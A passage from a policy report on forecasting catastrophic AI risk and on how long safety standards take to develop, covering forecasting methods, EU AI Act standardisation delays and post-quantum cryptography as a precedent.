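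Taleb's 2020 paper also dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade" when used to assess such extremes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments had a different purpose. American intelligence agencies had funded them to improve answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers chose events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues see superforecasting and Taleb's work on extremes as complementary. In their illustration, catching 84% of real threats means accepting false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting reduces false alarms, but someone still has to decide how many to tolerate, and awareness of extremes should inform that decision.

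Tetlock and colleagues added that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether. If any story about systemic ruin were enough to justify a ban, a vocal group could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. People who take some of these stories seriously and dismiss others are making probability judgements without stating them. But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that nobody had tested superforecasters on rare, extreme events, and that the superforecasters' advantage might shrink to nothing as events become rarer.

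Taleb's side asks for "evidence of no harm" only where a threat multiplies and could bring down a whole system. That would include an engineered virus or self-spreading malware, but not a faulty diagnostic tool in one hospital. For threats that qualify, it warns against waiting for better data, because they are easiest to stop at the start.

Taleb and colleagues doubted that raising the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 after raising the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both groups can be right, because a revision matters only if it makes a different action worthwhile. A committee could also ask forecasters about several thresholds of severity instead of one.

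### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on a question that nobody will be able to score in their lifetimes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding them for predicting one another. Organisers split people with strong records into separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. The scheme works only if forecasters believe at least some of the others will make a real effort, because if everyone expects everyone else to write down zero without thinking, writing zero becomes the best strategy.

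The experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is good but covers short periods. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast outcomes such as vaccinations, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to reciprocal scoring, Brier scoring or no scoring. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as accurate as Brier scoring did, and both groups were more accurate than people who expected no score. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

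A second study tried the method on questions whose answers could not be checked. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly by estimated lives saved (rank correlation 0.83). Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings, but cast doubt on the high ranking of stay-at-home orders. The teams' close agreement also did not prevent shared errors. The forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 under existing policies, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

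That weakness is worse for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that little evidence could change a forecaster's mind about extinction, so more effort may not make forecasts more accurate. People who want to match the other team may start from the XPT's published median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock answer in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. A forecast for the end of 2032 is just beyond that range.

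A committee may get more from how the COVID-19 study worded its questions about policies. Forecasters can easily confuse a policy's effects with its causes. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster might predict more deaths in a future with a mask rule while believing that masks save lives. Karger and colleagues avoided this by asking what would happen if a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters could estimate risk with and without a draft standard in the same way, and the difference would be an estimate of how much risk the standard removes.

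### Near-term signs of a long-term risk

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and which events in the next few years would change that estimate. They wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers. Arranged in sequence, such questions form a tree, with a revised estimate of the risk at the end of each branch.

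A question is informative if the answer is likely to move the estimate a long way. A question about an event that would move it a long way but almost certainly won't happen is therefore not very informative. In an example from the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning event. The estimate rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it does not. The weighted average of the two is still 1%, as it must be if the sceptic is consistent.

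Eight superforecasters rated the questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. A question about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

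Eight raters are very few, and they were predicting how they would change their minds, which people may do badly. It can also be unclear whether an event should raise or lower the estimate. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI took away people's freedoms in this way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might push governments to act and so reduce the danger. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration did expect the risk to fall after deadly or very damaging warning events, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A committee that wants to use such an event as a trigger should therefore decide in advance how it would interpret the event.

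The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar use of near-term questions. Planners write several scenarios and give each one a cluster of questions whose answers would show early whether it was coming true. This method would suit the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress, which have no probabilities.

### What a decision needs

A committee usually needs to know only whether the probability of a catastrophe is high enough to make a precaution worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. A cheap precaution, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, costs $0.5 billion and cuts the probability by a tenth. An expensive one, such as months of outside testing before every release, costs $30 billion and cuts it by half. The expected benefit of each precaution is the original probability, times the fraction by which the precaution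 cuts it, times $5 trillion.

| Precaution | Cost | Benefit minus cost at 0.3% | Benefit minus cost at 3% | Pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.5 billion | +$1 billion | +$14.5 billion | 0.1% |
| Costly | $30 billion | −$22.5 billion | +$45 billion | 1.2% |

The cheap precaution is worth adopting at both probabilities, so the committee can adopt it while forecasters still disagree. The costly precaution is worth adopting only at the higher one, 3%. Raising an estimate from 15% to 17% would change neither decision, but raising it from 1% to 10% would make the costly precaution worthwhile.

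If the committee trusts both forecasts equally, it should use their average, 1.65%, and adopt the costly precaution. High estimates dominate an average, so any upward bias matters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also note that scoring rules lead an unsure forecaster to report the mean of the plausible values, which can be well above the median. For someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible, the mean is 0.37%. But the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

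The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If the loss were $50 trillion, the costly precaution would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.12%, so both forecasters should support it. If someone counts all future generations and treats extinction as an almost infinite loss, any probability justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Expected loss is a better guide for harms that are very large but limited.

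The assumed reduction in risk may be the weakest input, since a precaution that does not work is useless however likely the catastrophe is. Published forecasts already account for some precautions, so a low probability does not show that those precautions are unnecessary. As a reader of the essay noted, the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth may be tiny because people would deflect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise an objection that no calculation can answer. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies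 should also do well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has less force against a voluntary standard, at least until a law makes the standard binding.

### Choosing for many futures

Robust decision-making lets people choose without first agreeing on a probability. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and presents the method as a way to improve decisions instead. In ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on AI x-risk and bureaucracy*, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, who used to work on precise probabilistic forecasts, describes research on robust decision-making as the counterpart to that work.

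Analysts list possible policies, vary the uncertain inputs to create many futures, and calculate how each policy would do in each future. They then look for the conditions in which a policy fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in nearly all of the futures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, recommends this approach for AI, with thousands of scenarios and with policies that people can adapt as events unfold.

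The invented six-step model of one group misusing AI has three possible values for each step, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible futures. The cheap precaution is worth its cost in 216 of them, and the expensive one in only 4 of the 729. These counts are not probabilities, because the futures are not equally likely, but they show which input matters most. The cheap precaution is worth its cost in only 8 of the 243 futures where the chance that an attempt works technically is at its low value of 3%, but in 151 of the 243 where that chance is at its high value of 30%. Repeating the laboratory trial with novices would provide evidence about that step, so it may help the committee more than another survey about catastrophe in general.

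People must still decide what they most want to avoid. The cheap precaution loses no money at either 0.3% or 3%, but at 3% it does $30.5 billion worse than the costly one, whose own largest shortfall is $23.5 billion. A committee that dislikes waste would choose the cheap precaution, while one that wants to keep its greatest possible regret small would choose the costly one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work through such choices together. They might also find a better option, such as adopting the cheap precaution now and drafting the costly one to take effect only if a trigger shows that the danger is close. The committee would then risk wasting the cost of drafting an unused standard, which is tiny compared with $30 billion.

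## How long does it take to make a standard?

Drafting a precaution in advance helps only if the committee finishes before the danger arrives. ISO allows up to three years for an international standard. Most of Europe's AI standards have already taken longer than that, and the delay is one reason legislators have postponed part of the AI Act.

### The stages of an international standard

ISO and IEC take a standard through six stages. The times below come from ISO's planning sheet and *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge.

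| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the committee hurries |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | The whole committee comments on the draft | 8 weeks by default, up to 16; the committee can skip it |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 for voting |
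| Approval | National members vote again | 8 weeks; skipped by default |
| Publication | ISO edits and proofreads the text | About 4 months |

Once members approve a proposal, an ISO committee has up to 24 months to reach the enquiry stage and up to 36 months to publish. The vote on the proposal adds about three months before that, and the official rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, provide for a preliminary stage even earlier. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that sponsors must also show that the work is necessary, for example because it meets a market need. This is another obstacle to a standard for a danger that has not yet affected any industry.

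Fixed periods make up less than a third of the 36 months. After the proposal, the default route allows 8 weeks for committee comments, 20 for translation and the enquiry vote, and about 16 for publication, a total of 44 weeks, or about ten months. The other 26 months are for writing the text and settling objections. Shorter votes would therefore save little time, but a committee that starts with a nearly finished text can save a great deal by going straight from proposal to enquiry. Standard Norge gives nine months as the shortest possible time.

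Even nine months is long compared with how quickly AI abilities spread. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models anyone can download were about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A committee that began work when such an ability first appeared at a leading company would probably finish after the ability had spread to people with no reason to follow the standard.

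Projects can also go backwards or be cancelled. ISO's *Stage codes*, the numbers that record a project's progress, include codes for returning a proposal to its author, sending a draft back to the working group and deleting a project. If a committee misses a limit date, it must act or the project will eventually be cancelled. A project about an uncertain future threat may be especially at risk of cancellation, because its members will have more urgent work.

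ISO's members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If a committee published a standard at the end of 2029, the first compulsory review might not come until the end of 2034. The committee could reopen it sooner, but a revision goes through most of the same stages as a new standard.

### Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations to produce standards by April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Legislators had not yet adopted the Act at the time of the request, so the committee was writing standards for a law whose text could still change.

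In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together, according to the European Commission's reply to a later inquiry by the European Ombudsman. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June the Commission issued an updated request with a deadline of August 2025, and the two bodies missed that too.

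The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then adopted emergency measures in October 2025, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. Any draft that passed the enquiry vote would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

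*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern has some basis, because when a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. The enquiry is the public's main chance to comment, so a good outside criticism might not affect the edition that companies first use to comply with the law. However, existing rules allowed the shorter procedure, and national members could still reject a draft at the enquiry.

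The Commission listed the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. That draft was about to enter its enquiry when the boards acted, so its completion is weak evidence that the small drafting group worked. The other standards were still being developed in late October, according to the European Parliament's research service. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several might not arrive until April 2027.

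The delay changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for the uses listed in the Act and 12 months for AI built into regulated products, with a final deadline for each (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Commission expected the postponement to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while the European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the postponement.

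Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 29 May 2026, nine weeks before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

| Event | Date | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline for the standards | April 2025 | 23 |
| Second deadline | August 2025 | 27 |
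| Original start of the rules for listed uses | August 2026 | 39 |
| First standard listed | October 2026 | 41 |
| Several other standards expected | April 2027 | 47 |
| New start of the rules for listed uses | December 2027 | 55 |
| New start of the rules for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 63 |

The Commission allowed 23 months, and several of the standards will probably take about twice that. If it made a similar request in December 2026 and each step took as long as before, the rules would start to apply between July 2031 and March 2032. That is close to the six-year planning figure, but it assumes that a suitable law is already in progress. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before it asked for the standards.

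None of these standards is specifically about frontier AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier systems. If it requested them that month and the work went at the same pace, the first standard would appear in May 2030.

AI changed a great deal in the 41 months between the request and the first listed standard. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If it doubled every 131 days, the rate measured since 2023, it would have grown about 700-fold over those 41 months. At the slower long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would have grown about 80-fold. In the six months after the second missed deadline, the horizon of leading models rose from about two hours to about 12.

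A standard goes out of date more slowly than these figures might suggest. The European requests cover data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, and these will still be necessary for more capable systems. But the methods may need to change. A person can check each answer from a system that ranks job applicants, whereas an agent that works alone for 12 hours may take thousands of steps before anyone looks at the result.

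### Why the work ran late

The standards newsletter adamleonsmith points out that parts of the AI Act have no counterpart in existing international standards, and that the Commission was asking for standards where no accepted state of the art existed. Committees usually write down what leading companies already do, but here they had to develop some of the methods themselves.

They also had to meet legal requirements that ordinary voluntary standards do not. The Commission checks that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, could not satisfy the Act's rule on quality management, because the two define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is mainly concerned with harm to people's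 health, safety and rights. An international standard on frontier AI could fail in Europe for the same reason, and CEN and CENELEC would then have to write another.

One item on the Commission's checklist is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This could be a particular problem for work on future threats, because a process standard, which might require a developer to keep looking for new dangers, fits the rule badly. The rule cannot be absolute, though, since the first standard the Commission listed was on quality management.

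Reaching consensus also took time. Few European standards committees have been as big or as varied as JTC 21, according to the newsletter, and its members found it hardest to agree on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. CMS sees a tension between standards, which are usually optional, and the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that could once have ignored a clause they disliked now have a strong reason to fight it.

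Standards bodies do not pay most of the experts. Their employers generally cover their time, which favours large companies. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses rely partly on EU grants. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. According to the Commission, long procedures and the cost of taking part are among these groups' main difficulties. Delay can therefore make a committee less balanced, because the participants with the least money are likely to leave first.

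It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed. Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because similar delays have affected much older products. The revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade. For some cybersecurity rules on radio equipment, no harmonised standard existed until 2025, and nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay an outside assessor instead of checking their own products. The newsletter chose these examples because they were late, so they do not show how often European standards are delayed.

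### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders cannot easily follow the work because confidentiality rules cover every unfinished project. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade union confederation publishes to widen participation, refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. A researcher who has found a new danger may therefore have no way to check whether a draft deals with it until the public enquiry, when much of the text is already settled.

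In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that it had no official figures on whom the experts worked for. It said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when listed in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also cited the committee's questionnaire, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This does not fully answer the complaint, because a consultant with corporate clients might count as independent,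 and a headcount does not show who has the most influence over a text.

Anjinho (2026), the Ombudswoman, wrote to the Commission in April that her team needed to look further into the matter, including whether it had legal means to require more openness. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

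### Faster routes

ISO and IEC publish some documents that need less agreement than a full standard. In ISO's project flowchart, a technical specification goes to publication without an enquiry or approval stage. This saves at least the 20 weeks of translation and voting, and the time spent answering comments from national members. But ISO's full membership doesn't vote on the document, and that vote is much of what makes a standard international. In Europe, a technical specification also cannot give companies a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can.

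NIST's "zero drafts" save time on the writing, which takes up most of the three years. If ISO had taken the first one, from July 2026, straight to an enquiry, the nine-month route would have produced a standard in April 2027 at the earliest. The drawback is that one government agency frames the text before the committee negotiates it. The members can rewrite the draft, but extensive changes would use up much of the time saved.

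The Commission used a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. They consulted companies and civil society groups but did not need their consensus, which helps explain why they finished while JTC 21 was missing its deadlines. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

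If standards don't appear, the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own binding technical requirements, called common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman it was not planning to do so at that stage. CADE reported that the Commission was preparing non-binding guidelines instead. Guidelines can fill a gap quickly and reduce the pressure for another postponement, but they leave companies less certain that they have done enough to comply.

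The UK proposes to start with best practice and turn it into standards later. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI says that AI's progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and it is especially concerned about risks that now emerge while a company is still developing a model. AISI wants to help developers establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and it is not seeking to impose requirements. In March 2025, its director said that nobody should expect mature standards for current uses of AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

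The United States is taking a similar approach to at least one problem. On 24 November, NIST asked for public comments on a draft about how to measure the extra ability that advanced AI gives its users, including those who might misuse it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Best practice of this kind depends on cooperation from the companies it is meant to guide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models, and that its early access to the most advanced ones has been under threat. If a company withdrew, AISI would lose its influence over that company and some of the evidence it needs to write good guidance for the others.

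This route may not lead to a formal standard much sooner, either. An international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a group spent two years preparing guidance and then used ISO's shortest process, the total would be 33 months, only three less than the normal limit. The network had other work, so a dedicated group might be faster. The main advantage is that developers can use the guidance as soon as it is published, and a committee can see what works before it votes.

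## Have standard-setting bodies prepared for a threat before it arrived?

Standard-setting bodies have done this at least once. In 2016 NIST began looking for cryptographic methods that a large quantum computer could not break, and it published the first standards for them in 2024. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could break the old methods. But the work took longer than six years, and adoption is far from complete. By December 2026 the standards also had a second use, because AI had discovered weaknesses in some of the older cryptography.

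### From a proof to a public contest

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets anyone check a digital signature. The older methods rely on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. For RSA, the problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could find those factors quickly. His algorithm also defeats elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. No machine at the time could run it on real keys, so cryptographers knew about the threat before anyone could carry it out.

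NIST called for replacements 22 years later, in December 2016. It wanted methods that run on ordinary computers but rely on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. Researchers submitted 82 candidates within a year, and 69 met the entry requirements. NIST published these and invited anyone to attack them. It advanced 26 to a second round in 2019, then seven finalists and eight reserves to a third in 2020. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017, since updated) lists six conferences where researchers presented their results.

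Attacks on the candidates changed the outcome of NIST's contest. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose four methods and kept several others for further study, including one called SIKE. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Both methods had survived more than four years of public scrutiny, so a faster contest might have made one of them a standard.

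NIST published three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The process took seven years and eight months, even though NIST made the final choices itself, without the national votes that ISO requires. If a body began work on an AI safeguard in December 2026 and took as long, the standard would appear in August 2034.

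Organisations then have to replace the old methods in browsers, bank cards, industrial equipment and everything else that uses them. NIST expects this to take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's timetable, which took almost two years to go from public draft to final version. The table also includes the earlier deadlines that the White House (2026) set in June for the US government's most important systems, excluding national security systems.

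| Step | Date | Years after Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST calls for candidates | December 2016 | 22 |
| NIST chooses four methods | July 2022 | 28 |
| NIST publishes three standards | August 2024 | 30 |
| Important federal systems must use new methods to agree keys | End of 2030 | 36 |
| NIST discourages the old methods everywhere | After 2030 | 36 |
| Important federal systems must use new digital signatures | End of 2031 | 37 |
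| NIST stops allowing the old methods | After 2035 | 41 |

*NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that after 2030 NIST will discourage the use of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size. But a deadline does not guarantee that organizations will prepare. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it checked. Many lacked expertise, a full list of the systems to replace, or a way to pay for the work.

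### When will the quantum computer arrive?

NIST started without an agreed date for the threat. In 2015 Michele Mosca, a mathematician who had long urged preparation, estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break a standard RSA key by 2026 and an even chance that one would do so by 2031. With 2026 nearly over, no quantum computer has come close to breaking such a key, and Mosca's estimate implied a six-in-seven chance that none would by now.

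The longest series of estimates began in 2019, three years after NIST's call. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector, commissions an annual survey from Mosca's company, evolutionQ. Specialists estimate how likely it is that, within a given number of years, someone will build a quantum computer able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 24 hours. They choose from ranges of probability, so the analysts publish two averages, one from an optimistic reading of those ranges and one from a pessimistic one, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* explains.

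Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* found that the 26 experts in the latest survey thought the threat was approaching faster than before. According to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, the two averages for the chance of it arriving within ten years were 28% and 49%, the highest in seven surveys, and half of the experts gave roughly 50% or more. Ten years from the survey is about 2035, when NIST's timetable ends, so these figures also approximate the chance that the threat will arrive before the slowest organisations have to be ready.

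The survey has weaknesses that a similar one for AI would share. The previous edition had 32 experts, so part of the change may come from who answered. EvolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum computers, a conflict of interest it declares in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024). An average can also hide two peaks in a forecast. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a paper on the danger to cryptocurrencies, combines the surveys with trends in hardware and in the resources an attack needs, and its forecast has two such peaks. In a hypothetical forecast with half the probability around 2031 and half around 2045, the average would be 2038, an unlikely date.

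Forecasters also have to track changes in both the size of quantum computers and the size an attack requires. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under one million through better algorithms, without any improvement in hardware. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI went wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress.

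### Mosca's inequality

Mosca also devised a simple test of whether an organisation has left enough time. It uses three quantities, which a post on a Cloud Security Alliance forum, *The Global Risk Institute published Quantum Threat Time Report 2024* (2024), lists as the shelf-life of the data, the migration time and the threat timeline. An organisation is already too late if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration will take, and z is the number of years until the threat arrives. We add x and y because the organisation keeps encrypting data with the old method until the last day of the migration, and that day's data must stay secret for x more years. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists.

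Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, migrating to quantum-resistant encryption takes eight years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The first two periods add up to 33 years, which is more than 15. If the hospital starts in December 2026, it finishes in December 2034, and the last records encrypted under the old method must stay secret until 2059. The quantum computer arrives in 2041, so those records could be exposed for 18 years. Migrating faster would help only partly, because a record encrypted under the old method today must stay secret for 10 years after the computer arrives. A payment company whose data is sensitive for one year needs only 1 + 8 = 9 years, so it has six years to spare.

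Digital signatures are less urgent because an attacker usually can't forge one that someone has already checked. This helps explain why the new key-agreement method has spread faster than the new signatures. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers support the key-agreement method, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

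In practice z is a probability distribution. An organisation for which x + y is ten years has a 28% to 49% chance of being too late, according to the survey. Its managers can decide whether that risk is acceptable without settling on a date.

The inequality can be adapted to AI systems that companies build into essential services:

s + r > z

Now s is how long a system installed before the standard stays in use, and r is the time between deciding that a rule is needed and people following it. The time until such systems become dangerous is z, for example because attackers have AI that can take them over. Suppose power companies keep an AI control system for seven years, the response takes five, and the danger arrives in six. Then s + r is 12 years, twice the time available. Companies could still install unprotected systems at the end of 2031 and run them until the end of 2038, six years after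 the danger began.

A danger that comes from a new model's own abilities needs a different version of the inequality. Older models lack the ability, so their time in use does not count, and the standard is too late if r > z. If developers publicly release a dangerous model's weights during that delay, nobody can recall the copies, so even a short delay could have permanent effects.

The evidence is best for r. The delayed rules in the EU's AI Act will apply 55 to 63 months after the Commission asked for standards, and NIST's work on cryptography will have taken 14 years from the call to the first federal deadline. Estimates of s are poor because companies haven't used AI agents in essential services long enough to show how long they keep them. The evidence is weakest for z, because nobody has agreed on a test for dangerous AI equivalent to the quantum survey's question about one machine and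 one key. Surveys about AI catastrophe do not fill this gap, since respondents are asked when the harm will happen, and a standard has to be in force before the ability appears.

### AI reached the old methods first

The quantum surveys gave no warning of a different threat to cryptography because they included no questions about it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved their target for replacing the old methods in their own systems from several years from now to the first half of 2027.

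The US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 2 December that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Neither the companies nor the agencies have described the weaknesses in detail, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

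NIST's preparation for one threat therefore gave it a remedy when another appeared. This was partly luck, since NIST did not choose the new methods to resist AI. But it had a good reason to move to different mathematics, and a replacement that protects against several threats is worth more than a forecast of any one of them would suggest. If NIST had waited until it could reliably date the first quantum computer, there might have been nothing to migrate to.

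### Do AI's discoveries threaten the new standards?

Anthropic's models have also attacked the mathematics behind the new standards. Three of the four methods that NIST chose in 2022 rely on problems that seem very hard to solve in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To make the methods efficient, their designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

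The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the computation needed to use this algorithm on NIST's standards as "galactic". Attacking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer, though they are also hopelessly impractical. The discovery matters mainly because the new attack takes roughly n^(log n) steps, where n is one measure of the lattice's size, and cryptographers had assumed that the number of steps would grow much faster with n. NIST's two published lattice standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the improvement does not directly apply to them.

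The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a separate result. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as:

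2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O notation omits a constant whose value is unknown. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is 1.05n for a thousand variables and 0.97n for a million. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than an exponential, but this advantage increases very slowly with n.

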